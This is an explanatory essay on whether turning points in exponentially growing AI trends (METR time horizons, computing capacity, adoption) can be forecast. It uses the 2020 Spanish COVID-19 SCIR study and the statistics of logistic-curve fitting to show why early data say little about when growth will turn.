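# Can the turning point of AI capability or adoption be forecast while growth is still exponential?

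## What is a turning point, and which AI curves might have one?

A turning point is a lasting change in how a quantity grows. For example, an epidemic begins to shrink, sales of a new appliance level off once most households own one, or a quantity that used to double every year starts taking two years to double. Several measures of artificial intelligence (AI) have grown exponentially for years, but such growth cannot keep the same pace forever in a finite world. People who plan around this growth want to know in advance when its pace will change.

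In the spring of 2020, epidemiologists also wanted to forecast a turning point during exponential growth. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, concluded that nobody can date an epidemic's peak with certainty while it is still growing, and that only the probabilities of different outcomes can be forecast with confidence. Whether AI forecasts face the same limit depends partly on the kind of growth and the kind of turning point.

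### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its speed of growth is proportional to its current size x, so dx/dt = r·x, where r is the growth rate. The doubling time is about 0.69 divided by r, so a quantity with a continuous growth rate of 10% a month doubles roughly every seven months. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same number, exponential growth is a straight line.

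The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst added a limit to this picture in 1838, when he was modelling populations. His logistic equation is

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K)

where K is the ceiling, the level at which growth stops. While x is tiny compared with K, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the equation is exponential growth in all but name. As x approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and takes the growth with it. The table compares the two for a quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles with every step, with a ceiling of 1,000 on the logistic curve.

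| Step | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic growth rate as a share of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 98% |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 94% |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 80% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 49% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 20% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 | 6% |

The curves differ by less than 2% through step 4, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide, but by step 14 one is seventeen times as large as the other.

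### Peaks, ceilings and breaks

"Turning point" can refer to three different events on curves like these.

One kind of turning point is the inflection point, where a rising curve stops steepening. The logistic curve in the table gains 144 between steps 6 and 8, 302 over the next two steps, then 298, then 139. It grows fastest as it passes 500, half its ceiling, just before step 10. If the curve counted everyone who had ever caught a disease, new cases would peak at this point, with half the eventual total still to come. The number of people infected at the same time peaks slightly later, because it falls only once recoveries and deaths outpace new infections. Castro and colleagues were trying to date this later peak.

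The curve in the table reaches 99% of its ceiling between steps 16 and 17, more than six steps after the inflection point. A ceiling is a level, so a forecaster can get it roughly right while missing the date by years.

A trend break is a change from one exponential growth rate to another, faster or slower, with no ceiling involved. Chip sales are an example. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Growth was slower after the surge but still exponential.

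The scale of a chart determines which of these events a reader can see. On an ordinary scale, the steepness of a logistic curve is r·x·(1 − x/K). Because x rises while the bracket falls, the steepness increases until x reaches half the ceiling, then declines. On a logarithmic scale, the steepness is the growth rate itself, r·(1 − x/K), which only falls. The line therefore bends downwards from the start, imperceptibly at first, and has no inflection point. A sudden trend break on this scale looks like a kink between two straight lines.

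This is why people who disagree about whether growth is slowing can sometimes both be right. At step 8, the logistic curve's growth rate has fallen by a fifth, so a careful reader of a logarithmic chart would report a slowdown, but the same curve is still getting steeper on an ordinary chart.

### Epidemic models and probabilities

The SIR model, the standard model of an epidemic, divides a population into three groups. Susceptible people can catch the disease, infected people can spread it, and removed people have recovered or died and can no longer catch or spread it. Infections happen when susceptible and infected people meet, so cases multiply while nearly everyone is susceptible. Infected people recover or die at a steady rate. Early on, each infected person infects more than one other on average. That average falls as susceptible people become scarcer, and the number of infected people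 peaks when the average reaches one. If nobody recovered or died, the number of infected people would follow the logistic equation, with the whole population as the ceiling.

Modellers often add groups, for instance for people in quarantine or in hospital. Castro and colleagues added one for susceptible people confined at home.

Forecasting with such a model requires estimating its rates from data, which never determine them exactly. Bayesian statistics expresses the remaining uncertainty as a posterior distribution, which gives the probabilities of the possible values after taking the data into account. Suppose an AI system solves 7 of 10 tasks, and that every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand. Its true success rate could well be 70%. It could also be 50% if the system was lucky, but 10% is now very unlikely. The central 95% of the posterior distribution, called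 the 95% interval, runs from about 39% to 89%. If the system had solved 70 of 100 tasks, the interval would have narrowed to about 60% to 78%.

The same logic applies to growth curves. Each plausible set of rates produces a curve with its own turning point, so uncertainty about the rates produces a range of possible dates. A forecaster can name a month if that range is narrow, but should report the whole range if it covers several years.

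### Capability

The best-known curve of AI capability comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure it tracks, the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

METR began with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, took people 56 minutes. Speeding up a financial testing tool by writing custom code for graphics chips took eight hours. METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, timed them, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks, it relied on researchers' estimates. AI systems then attempted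 each task about eight times.

Success rates fall as tasks get longer. For each AI system, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task and β sets how quickly success falls off. When t equals h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in early 2025, h came out at 59 minutes. At 80% reliability the time horizon was only about 15 minutes. Those two figures put β very close to 1, and the formula then implies about a one-in-three chance of success on a two-hour task and one in nine on an eight-hour task.

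This formula is also a logistic curve, but it describes how success falls with task length for one AI system at one moment. It has no bearing on whether progress over the years is logistic. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the estimates don't use release dates. Growth appears only when someone then plots each system's time horizon against its release date.

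METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the time horizon as a measure of difficulty, not of how long an AI can work unattended. The AI systems usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average over uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

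The time horizons of leading models from 2019 to early 2025 lie near a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. They calculated the interval by randomly resampling the tasks and attempts 10,000 times and measuring how much the estimate varied. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and got a similar estimate of 196 days.

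Individual estimates are much less certain than the slope, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every system's score in the same direction, which affects the slope less. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few were left to show the upper limit of its ability. METR now warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure too. Statisticians also dispute how to interpret the existing data.

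A time horizon has no built-in maximum, because there is always a longer task. A trend break is the easiest kind of turn to define on this curve, because an inflection point would require a ceiling, and nobody has identified one.

### Computing power

Computing power can be measured as a flow, the capacity of newly sold chips, or as a stock, the capacity of all chips in use. The 2.5-fold yearly growth since 2024 is growth in the flow, equivalent to doubling every nine months. The stock has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

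If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total computing capacity must gradually fall towards the same rate, because recent sales make up most of the total. A slowdown in sales therefore affects the total later and more gradually. The two rates seem to be converging. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the latest yearly growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold.

The 4.6 in Li's title refers to a different measure, the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps). Newer chips do this work better than their raw speed would suggest. Anyone claiming that computing power has reached a turning point therefore needs to specify which measure they mean. Sales are also uneven. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that one supplier, Broadcom, doubled its shipments of computing power in a single quarter.

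### Adoption

Adoption can be measured by the number of people who use AI, the share of firms that do, how heavily they use it, and what they pay. Some of these measures are still rising fast. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use has more than doubled.

Of the three curves, adoption looks most like an epidemic. The share of people or firms using AI cannot exceed 100%, so it must level off, though possibly at a much lower figure. Revenue has no such fixed limit, because existing customers can keep spending more long after the number of users stops growing.

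Adoption also depends on computing power. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to process them. If usage flattens, it might be because data centres are full, and growth could resume once new ones open.

Can anyone date a turn in each of the three curves before it happens? METR does not fit a logistic curve to the growth of time horizons because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small differences in data from the early part of such a curve would produce very different ceilings. If a turn can't be dated, it might still be possible to give a probability, such as a one-in-four chance that the doubling time of the time horizon will exceed a year by the end of 2028. Such a forecast would be useful only if events given a one-in-four chance happened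 about a quarter of the time.

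## What did the epidemic study find?

In the spring of 2020, the media reported very precise forecasts from some models of the COVID-19 pandemic. Susanna Manrubia, a physicist at the Spanish National Centre for Biotechnology, thought this was getting out of hand, according to Physics World's *Public should be informed of uncertainties in model predictions of COVID-19 spread*. She and three colleagues responded with a deliberately simple model. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020), they fitted it to Spain's case counts and examined how many different future courses of the epidemic were compatible with those counts.

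### A model of an epidemic under lockdown

In their SCIR model, the C stands for the susceptible people confined at home, whom the virus cannot reach. People move between the groups at these daily rates:

- β is the rate at which an infected person infects others when everyone is susceptible and nobody is confined.
- r and μ are the rates at which infected people recover and die. Only their sum matters for the number of infected people.
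- q is the rate at which susceptible people go into confinement.
- p is the rate at which they come out again, because they have essential jobs or because they break the rules.

If S is the number of susceptible people outside confinement, I the number of infected people and N the whole population, then

dI/dt = β·(S/N)·I − (r+μ)·I

The number of infected people grows for as long as β·S/N is larger than r+μ. In an ordinary SIR model, S falls only because people catch the disease. Here confinement lowers it too, and much faster. Castro and colleagues therefore assumed that infections alone barely reduce S, which still seemed true of most countries in July 2020. With that simplification, the share of the population exposed to the virus t days after confinement begins is

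S/N = [p + q·e^(−(p+q)t)] / (p+q)

This share starts at 1 and falls towards p/(p+q), the level at which as many people leave confinement each day as enter it.

The basic reproduction number, R₀ = β/(r+μ), is the average number of people each infected person infects at the start of the epidemic. Multiplying it by the exposed share gives the current reproduction number, which falls towards R₀·p/(p+q). If that final value is below one, the number of infected people eventually shrinks ("inhibition"). If it is above one, confinement only slows the epidemic ("mitigation"), and growth continues until so many people have caught the disease that too few remain susceptible to sustain it.

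The authors wrote the number of infected people as

I(t) = I₀·exp{[R*(t) − 1]·(r+μ)·t}

R*(t) = [R₀/(p+q)]·{p + q·[1 − e^(−(p+q)t)]/[(p+q)t]}

where I₀ is the number at the start of confinement. They call R*(t) the effective reproduction number. It is the average of the current reproduction number since confinement began, so it falls more slowly. The epidemic peaks when the current value reaches one, and at that moment the average is still higher.

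The middle estimates from the Spanish data were β = 0.425, r+μ = 0.021, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007 per day. At these rates, confinement eventually leaves only about 10% of people exposed, but R₀ is about 20, so each infected person still infects two others on average. This R₀ is several times higher than epidemiologists usually estimated for the original coronavirus. Castro and colleagues warn that such rates are "effective" values, which include the effects of everything that a simple model leaves out and need not match direct measurements.

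### Why a slowdown does not mean control

With these rates, the number of infected people doubles every 1.7 days before confinement. Afterwards, growth gradually slows until the doubling time is about 31 days. On a logarithmic scale, the line bends for several weeks and then becomes straight again with a gentler slope, so the trend breaks without reaching a peak.

Stronger confinement would also bend the line, but the line would keep bending until it turned downwards. The two scenarios look much the same in the early weeks, so a slowdown does not prove that an epidemic is coming under control.

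If there is a peak, its date follows from setting the current reproduction number to one and solving for t:

t_max = [1/(p+q)]·ln{βq / [(r+μ)(p+q) − βp]}

The bracket in the denominator is positive only when confinement is strong enough to stop the epidemic. Otherwise confinement never produces a peak, so the formula gives no date. The table applies the formulas to three epidemics that differ only in p. The two lower values of p are illustrative and do not come from the Spanish data. Each epidemic starts with one unit of infected people on the day confinement begins.

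| Days since confinement began | p = 0.002 | p = 0.003 | p = 0.007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 19.7 |
| 18 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| 30 | 192 | 202 | 245 |
| 60 | 341 | 415 | 874 |
| 120 | 246 | 432 | 3,594 |
| Date of peak | day 62 | day 87 | none |

On day 18, the epidemic that never peaks is only about 8% larger than the one that peaks on day 62, a gap that reporting errors could easily hide. By day 120, the epidemic that never peaks is nearly 15 times as large as the other.

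The peak date is most sensitive to p near the threshold, which is about 0.0032 here. Raising p from 0.002 to 0.003, so that an extra 0.1% of confined people go out each day, delays the peak by 25 days. Raising it from 0.003 to 0.0032 delays the peak by another 35 days, and raising it slightly further removes the peak altogether.

Some models exclude this possibility by assumption. If p is zero, everyone eventually ends up in confinement and the epidemic always peaks, however slowly people go in. Castro and colleagues criticise a model with irreversible quarantine because quarantine of any strength stops the epidemic in it. The logistic curve has the same limitation because its equation includes a ceiling, so a forecaster who fits one to a slowing epidemic assumes that growth will stop and estimates only when.

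### What the Spanish data showed before the peak

The authors used official daily records, which began on 28 February 2020. Schools and universities closed on 11 March, which the authors took as the start of confinement. A strict lockdown followed on 14 March, and on 30 March the government closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks. The main fit stops on 29 March, so it covers only the free spread of the virus and 18 days of the first measures.

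The authors fitted the model to two daily series, the number of active cases and the number of people who had newly recovered or died. Most infections went undetected, so they assumed that the true number was proportional to the number of diagnosed cases. Before fitting, they treated all values of β and r+μ between 0 and 1 per day as equally likely, and did the same for all values of p and q between 0 and 5. The data then narrowed these ranges to a posterior distribution.

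The model fit the past data well, but its 95% interval ranged from a curve that flattened to one in which active cases kept growing exponentially, only more slowly than before. Across all the plausible rates, the calculated chance was 26% that the measures would stop the epidemic and 74% that they would only slow it. Even if the measures did stop the epidemic, the date of the peak was uncertain.

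They also fitted the model to each of Spain's regions. It again matched the past well, but the forecasts differed greatly. In several regions, the first lockdown had almost no chance of stopping the epidemic. The forecasts were most spread out in regions close to the threshold, where the epidemic had started earlier.

Active cases in Spain peaked around 18 April, which had only a one-in-four chance according to the fit. A single epidemic can't show whether that probability was well chosen, so this outcome does not make the forecast wrong.

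The forecast also covered only what would happen under the first lockdown, and a second, stricter round of closures began the day after the data ended. Castro and colleagues think these closures may have played an important part in stopping the epidemic, and that the low chance of a peak without them seems to justify them. But nobody observed what would have happened in Spain without them, so the data cannot show how much they mattered.

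The 26% figure may have been too low even for the first lockdown, because the model has no delay between infection and diagnosis. Many people who tested positive in late March had caught the virus before they were confined, which would have made the lockdown look less effective than it was. The authors note that adding a latent period to such models delays the epidemic without changing its general character. That is a fair defence of their argument about uncertainty, but a delay of a week or two matters a great deal with only 18 days of data.

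### After the peak

Data from after the peak confirm that it has happened, but they don't determine when the epidemic will end. The researchers repeated the fit with data up to 18 April and then up to 9 May. The forecast intervals looked narrower than before, but the actual numbers still departed from the most likely forecast after about two weeks.

The authors defined the end of the epidemic as the first day with fewer than 1,000 confirmed cases. The fit to data through 9 May put that day around the end of October 2020, with a spread of about three months. They could not continue the comparison for long because Spain stopped publishing the number of recoveries on 17 May.

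Even the three-month range was based on the assumption that conditions would stay the same. By the time the study came out in October, Spain was in a second wave. CSIC's *Un estudio muestra que los modelos tradicionales no pueden predecir con certeza* (2020), a press release from Spain's national research council, reports that the researchers could not determine how large that wave would be or how long it would last. A model with fixed rates cannot produce a second wave once it has passed its peak.

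### Would perfect data solve the problem?

Spain's records were incomplete and noisy, which may have caused the uncertainty. To test this, the authors simulated an epidemic with their own equations, which gave them a complete record without errors. They used the middle estimates from Spain, with p = 0.007, so confinement could never stop the simulated epidemic. Then they fitted the model to the growing phase alone, as if they did not know the rates.

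The forecasts still fanned out. The fit gave a 3% chance that the epidemic was under control, although the true rates ruled this out.

Even perfect data leave some doubt about the rates because the fitting method, like any method for real data, must allow for random errors of unknown size, so slightly different rates remain plausible. Someone who knew that both the data and the model were exact could in principle calculate the rates from a handful of points, but real forecasters never know that. The test is therefore strong evidence of a practical limit, though it does not prove that the early data contain no information about the outcome.

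Clean data also helped considerably. A 3% chance of control is much closer to the truth than 26%, and a government could reasonably act on it. The paper's heading for this part is "Better data are necessary, but not sufficient."

Adding days of data one at a time sometimes widened the range of forecasts, with both the simulated and the Spanish data. One likely reason is that a new data point can move the estimates closer to the threshold, where small differences in the rates matter more. But Manrubia, in *The Uncertain Future in How a Virus Spreads*, describes a model of the epidemic in Illinois whose range of outcomes narrowed significantly as its makers added data.

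More detailed models don't easily solve this problem. Adding age groups, hospitals or travel makes a model more realistic, but it also adds rates to estimate. Many different combinations of rates often fit the data equally well, which is called an identifiability problem. Independent measurements can determine some of the rates. Mobile phone data, for instance, can indicate how well people follow the rules. But according to Castro and colleagues, many combinations of the remaining rates often still match the past data.

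### The comparison with weather

The authors compare epidemics to the weather. In 1972 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a talk on whether a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He had discovered that the weather is chaotic, meaning that two almost identical states of the atmosphere grow apart exponentially even though they obey the same laws. Nobody can measure the atmosphere perfectly, so detailed forecasts fail after a week or so. People have learned to plan around probabilities instead, such as a 30% chance of rain.

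Growing epidemics also amplify small differences, but Castro and colleagues state that epidemic dynamics are not chaotic. If two epidemics in the SCIR model have the same rates and one starts with 1% more cases, it will have 1% more cases throughout the growth phase. In a chaotic system, that percentage gap would grow.

Epidemics are hard to forecast because the rates are uncertain. If the number of cases might be growing by 3% or 4% a day, the two forecasts differ by about a third after 30 days and by a factor of more than 2.5 after 100 days. Even with an exact count of today's cases, removing that difference would take a better estimate of the growth rate, which can change.

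Epidemics are harder to forecast than the weather in one respect, because people respond to them by changing their behaviour and governments respond by changing the rules. Manrubia points out that forecasts from SIR models hold only while the rules stay fixed and people follow them. In Illinois, forecasts failed when students who had tested positive went to parties and classes. She considers it an open question how far ahead pandemic models can be valid.

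### What the authors concluded

Castro and colleagues say the limit on dating a peak in advance also applies to the end of an epidemic, even after the peak has passed. They say reliable forecasts are possible over a short period, but give no fixed length for it. Beyond that period, they write, "only probabilities of different outcomes can be confidently given". Those probabilities depend on specific measures and rates, and lose their value if either changes. According to CSIC's press release, Manrubia considers it possible to forecast, for example, the probability that the peak will come before a given date.

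Outside experts found this sensible but not surprising. Samir Bhatt, who models infectious diseases at Imperial College London, told Physics World that unpredictability was not a new finding, though he saw value in drawing attention to it. David Dowdy, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought no COVID-19 model should project more than a few weeks ahead.

The authors also claim that exponentially growing dynamics in general are "intrinsically unpredictable". They have less evidence for this, because they tested only one model, on one country and its regions and on data simulated with the same model. They expect similar results from other models that divide people into groups, provided that exponential growth and decline dominate and that the model can represent confinement. This is plausible because the argument depends on the threshold and on uncertain rates rather than on the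 details of the virus. But the most striking result, that the same data fit both a peak and continued growth, requires a system close to such a threshold. Farther from the threshold, a forecaster could be fairly sure whether a peak was coming but still unsure of its date.

The study advised governments to apply the strongest possible measures as early as possible if they wanted few infections and a short lockdown. It found no justification for waiting merely because growth had begun to slow.

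A government that acts this early has even less information than was available for the Spanish fit, because the data don't yet show how the epidemic will respond to distancing. A commentary in *PNAS*, the journal that published the study, illustrates the difficulty with two diseases that have the same early case counts but respond differently to distancing. The SCIR model can produce such a pair. The first disease has the Spanish rates, β = 0.425 and r+μ = 0.021, so people stay infectious for about 48 days on average. The second spreads faster, with β = 0.604, but people stay infectious for only five days on average, so r+μ = 0.2. In both, the number of infected people doubles every 1.7 days.

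If people are confined in the same way in both epidemics, with q = 0.062 and p = 0.007, confinement never brings the first disease to a peak, but the second peaks after about 20 days. The second disease has a basic reproduction number of 3, compared with 20 for the first, so the same lockdown is more than enough to stop it. Before the lockdown, observers could have told the two diseases apart from daily counts of recoveries and deaths, but not from the number of infected people.

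## Why does early growth say so little about where it will end?

The Spanish epidemic was close to a threshold, so small errors in the estimated rates determined whether a forecast showed a peak. A logistic curve has no such threshold. It always levels off, and its growth rate r and ceiling K are constant. Even so, some short algebra shows why forecasters learn little from early data about when it will turn.

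### From the ceiling to the date

A quantity that starts at x₀ and follows the logistic equation has, after time t, the value

x(t) = K / [1 + (K/x₀ − 1)·e^(−rt)]

At the inflection point x is half of K, so the term added to 1 in the denominator must itself equal 1. Solving for t gives the date:

t* = (1/r)·ln(K/x₀ − 1)

While x₀ is far below K, subtracting 1 makes almost no difference, so t* is roughly the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between x₀ and K. Doubling the ceiling therefore delays the turning point by one doubling time. If a forecaster knows the ceiling only to within a factor of ten, the possible dates span about 3.3 doubling times, because 2^3.3 is about 10. That is ten days for a disease whose cases double every three days, and 13 months for a trend that doubles every four months. At METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months, it is nearly two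 years.

Errors in the estimated growth rate also matter. If the inflection point is ten doublings away, underestimating the doubling time by 10% makes the forecast date one doubling time too early.

Even a thousandfold disagreement about the ceiling shifts the date of the turning point by only ten doubling times. But early data put almost no upper limit on the ceiling. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* demonstrates this with simulated clumps of growing cells, where early measurements show only that the final size must be larger than the sizes already seen.

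### How faint the early bend is

Long before its inflection point, a logistic curve already lies slightly below the exponential it started on. At n doubling times before the inflection point, the exponential has reached K·2^(−n) and the logistic K/(1 + 2^n), where K is the logistic's ceiling. The exponential is larger by a factor of 1 + 2^(−n), so the logistic is log₂(1 + 2^(−n)) doublings behind. Multiplying this gap by the doubling time gives the logistic's lag in time.

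| Doubling times before the inflection point | Share of ceiling reached | Gap in doublings | Lateness, doubling every 3 days | Lateness, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.04 | 3 hours | 5 days |
| 4 | 6% | 0.09 | 6 hours | 11 days |
| 3 | 11% | 0.17 | 12 hours | 21 days |
| 2 | 20% | 0.32 | 23 hours | 39 days |
| 1 | 33% | 0.58 | 42 hours | 71 days |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 3 days | 4 months |

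When a logistic curve has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it is that same percentage below the exponential it first followed, so at 11% of the ceiling it is 11% below. The trend that doubles every four months reaches this point a year before its inflection point, when it is three weeks behind the exponential.

Measurement errors are often larger than the early gap between an exponential and an S-curve. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Theodore Modis, a physicist who has fitted thousands of S-curves, recalls returning to his data on US AIDS cases after ten years and finding that old figures differed by up to 80% from the ones he had used. In AI, the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 3.7 doublings wide, about twenty times the gap between the two curves at three doublings before the turn.

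A forecaster would also see smaller gaps than those in the table, because nobody knows the original exponential exactly. A straight line fitted to the data on a logarithmic scale is less steep than the true exponential, which hides part of the slowdown. With seven perfect measurements, one per doubling, ending two doublings before the inflection point, the last measurement is 0.32 doublings below the true exponential but only 0.08 below the best-fitting line.

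### How long a turn takes to show

If the bend is too faint to see in advance, it can only be detected afterwards. The table shows how long that takes for daily case counts and for an assumed five AI releases a year. It assumes that the growth rate suddenly halves, which is also how far it has fallen at a logistic curve's inflection point. An analyst has 15 observations from before the break, knows when the break happened, and tests whether the slope has changed on a logarithmic scale. A common statistical standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real change. To meet it, the change in slope must be 2.8 times its standard error, which is the typical error in the estimated change.

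| Typical error of one observation | Daily counts, doubling every 3 days | Five AI releases a year, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 doublings (about 15%) | 4 days | 3 releases (7 months) |
| 0.5 doublings (about 40%) | 10 days | 6 releases (14 months) |
| 1 doubling (a factor of two) | 27 days | 11 releases (26 months) |

The AI trend needs fewer observations because it grows more between them, but a new one arrives only every ten weeks. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to a typical error of nearly one doubling. Part of that error is common to all systems and barely affects the slope, so the middle row may be closer to the truth. Even in that row, a forecast that extends the old trend would be about 3.5 times the actual value by the time the break becomes clear. A gradual bend, or a break at an unknown date, would take longer to detect.

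In an epidemic, reporting adds a further delay. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that European cases doubled about every three days before governments intervened. People typically entered the statistics when they reached hospital, at least nine days after infection. Daily cases in Britain and Italy therefore kept growing at the old rate for about nine days after the first national measures, and in Britain they rose roughly eightfold. The delay depends on what officials count. In the simulations of *Dynamics of COVID-19 under social distancing measures*, mild infections peaked about 7 days after a 70% effective measure began, severe ones after 17 and critical ones after 30.

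### Fitting the whole curve to noisy data

A forecaster who fits a logistic curve uses all the data at once. With perfect data, three points would be enough to find the growth rate, the ceiling and the date of the inflection point.

For three equally spaced points x₁, x₂ and x₃, the ceiling is

K = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁)² / (x₂·G), where G = x₂/x₃ − x₁/x₂

Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem (2022) call G the growth metric in *Accuracy of predicting epidemic outbreaks*. G is exactly zero for exponential growth, so it is close to zero early on a logistic curve, and the formula divides by G.

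Small errors in early measurements can greatly change the estimated ceiling. A logistic curve that rises from 1 towards a ceiling of 1,000 has values of 1, 3.99 and 15.76 at steps 0, 2 and 4. Fitting a logistic curve to the exact values gives the correct ceiling. If the last measurement is 1% too low, the estimate falls to 468. If it is 0.5% too high, the estimate rises to about 2,280, and if it is 1% too high, no logistic curve passes through the three points. With measurements at steps 6, 8 and 10, which run up to the inflection point, a 1% error in the last value changes the estimated ceiling by less than 4%.

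Prasse and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, derived a general formula for this amplification. In their example, a third of the way to the inflection point, an error in the latest count produces an error more than 10,000 times as large in the estimated ceiling. The curve has then reached only 0.7% of its ceiling, so a 1% error in the count would shift the estimate by at least two-thirds of the ceiling's true value. They conclude that accurate long-term predictions of an epidemic are possible only after new infections have peaked.

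The Delft researchers also simulated epidemics on networks of 500 groups with differing infection rates. Total infections still followed a logistic curve closely, so the conclusion does not depend on everyone mixing evenly. It does assume constant infection rates, which the researchers describe as the optimistic case.

Logistic curves fitted to the first third of the first COVID-19 wave in Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and South Africa matched the past well, but their forecasts were good for only about four days and the totals they predicted were too low. But the errors in the estimated growth rate and inflection date shrank roughly in proportion as G grew. Because G depends only on past data, a forecaster can at least tell whether a fit is becoming more trustworthy.

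The animation in Constance Crozier's *Forecasting s-curves is hard* shows the same instability. Crozier generated points from an S-curve, added random errors, and refitted the curve as each point arrived. The estimates were very bad during the exponential phase. They were still wrong with more than 40 points, when the data had reached the nearly straight middle of the curve, and settled only once growth began to level off. This was a single simulated curve, so it doesn't establish how many points are enough in general. Still, the task was easier than any real forecast because the data really did come from an S-curve.

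Alain Debecker and Modis estimated the uncertainty using some 35,000 fits to simulated data. Their rule of thumb, in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), is that the ceiling is uncertain by less than 20%, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%. But by the time the data cover half the curve, growth has already reached the inflection point. The uncertainty is much smaller when the data cover more of the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) applies the same study's tables to American oil from traditional wells, where the data cover 85% of the curve, and gives an uncertainty of 2.8% on the ceiling and three months on the midpoint, which fell in June 1976.

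Fits to early data also tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis warns that fitting programs have this bias, and even after he corrected for it, his forecast of the total number of American Nobel laureates proved 18% too low ten years later. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues found in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) that early estimates of the ceiling often drift towards twice the current level, which puts the inflection point at about the present day. They suggest treating such a ceiling as a lower bound. One of their examples is oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, while production has kept rising.

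### Many parameters, one curve

Statisticians call a model structurally identifiable if perfect data would determine a single set of parameter values, and practically identifiable if real, noisy data can do so too. The logistic curve is structurally identifiable, because three exact points determine it, but it is not practically identifiable for most of its early growth.

The SIR model behaves the same way. *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (Melikechi, Young and colleagues, 2021) simulated an epidemic resembling New York's before its lockdown, in a population of ten million with a basic reproduction number of 3. The study added random errors to the daily infections 1,000 times and fitted the model to each version, using data right up to the peak. The estimated reproduction number ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. At the low end, infections start to decline once 47% of people are immune,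 and at the high end only once 80% are.

In nearly all the estimates, the infection rate minus the recovery rate was almost the same. That difference is the early growth rate, which the data determine well, but how the epidemic ends depends on the ratio of the two rates. Cleaner data would give a narrower range of estimates, since the noise Melikechi and colleagues chose for illustration was large, with a typical error of about 32,000 infections a day. They also derived an approximate formula for the gap between the best-matched pairs of epidemics, which starts near zero and grows exponentially. Their numerical checks suggest that the formula holds for about the first 80% of the time before the peak.

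### When the shape of the curve is unknown

So far the forecaster has known that growth is logistic and has only had to find the right numbers. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* that this misses the main difficulty. A sigmoid is any S-shaped curve, and there are many besides the logistic one. Their general equation is

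dx/dt = r·x·H(x)

where H is a damping term that falls from 1 to 0 as x rises to the ceiling. On a logistic curve, H is 1 − x/K. In an epidemic, that would be correct if everyone had the same number of friends, picked at random from the whole population, and met them all equally often. Real social networks are different, so damping can begin earlier or later.

Sandberg and colleagues give an extreme example in which H stays at exactly 1 until x reaches half the ceiling, then falls in a straight line to 0. Growth is purely exponential until the inflection point, which arrives without warning. Even an infinite number of perfect measurements from before that point would be compatible with any higher ceiling, so the ceiling is structurally unidentifiable from early data.

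They also simulated two epidemics in a population split into two groups, one with 10% of the people and one with 90%. The groups had different levels of immunity and different incubation periods in each epidemic. Total cases followed the same path for 18 days and then diverged sharply. New technologies may spread similarly. The first users are enthusiasts, and if later users behave differently, data on the enthusiasts contain no information about when growth will slow.

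Choosing the logistic curve hides this uncertainty, producing what Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty". A 95% interval from a logistic fit covers errors in the parameters but assumes that growth is logistic.

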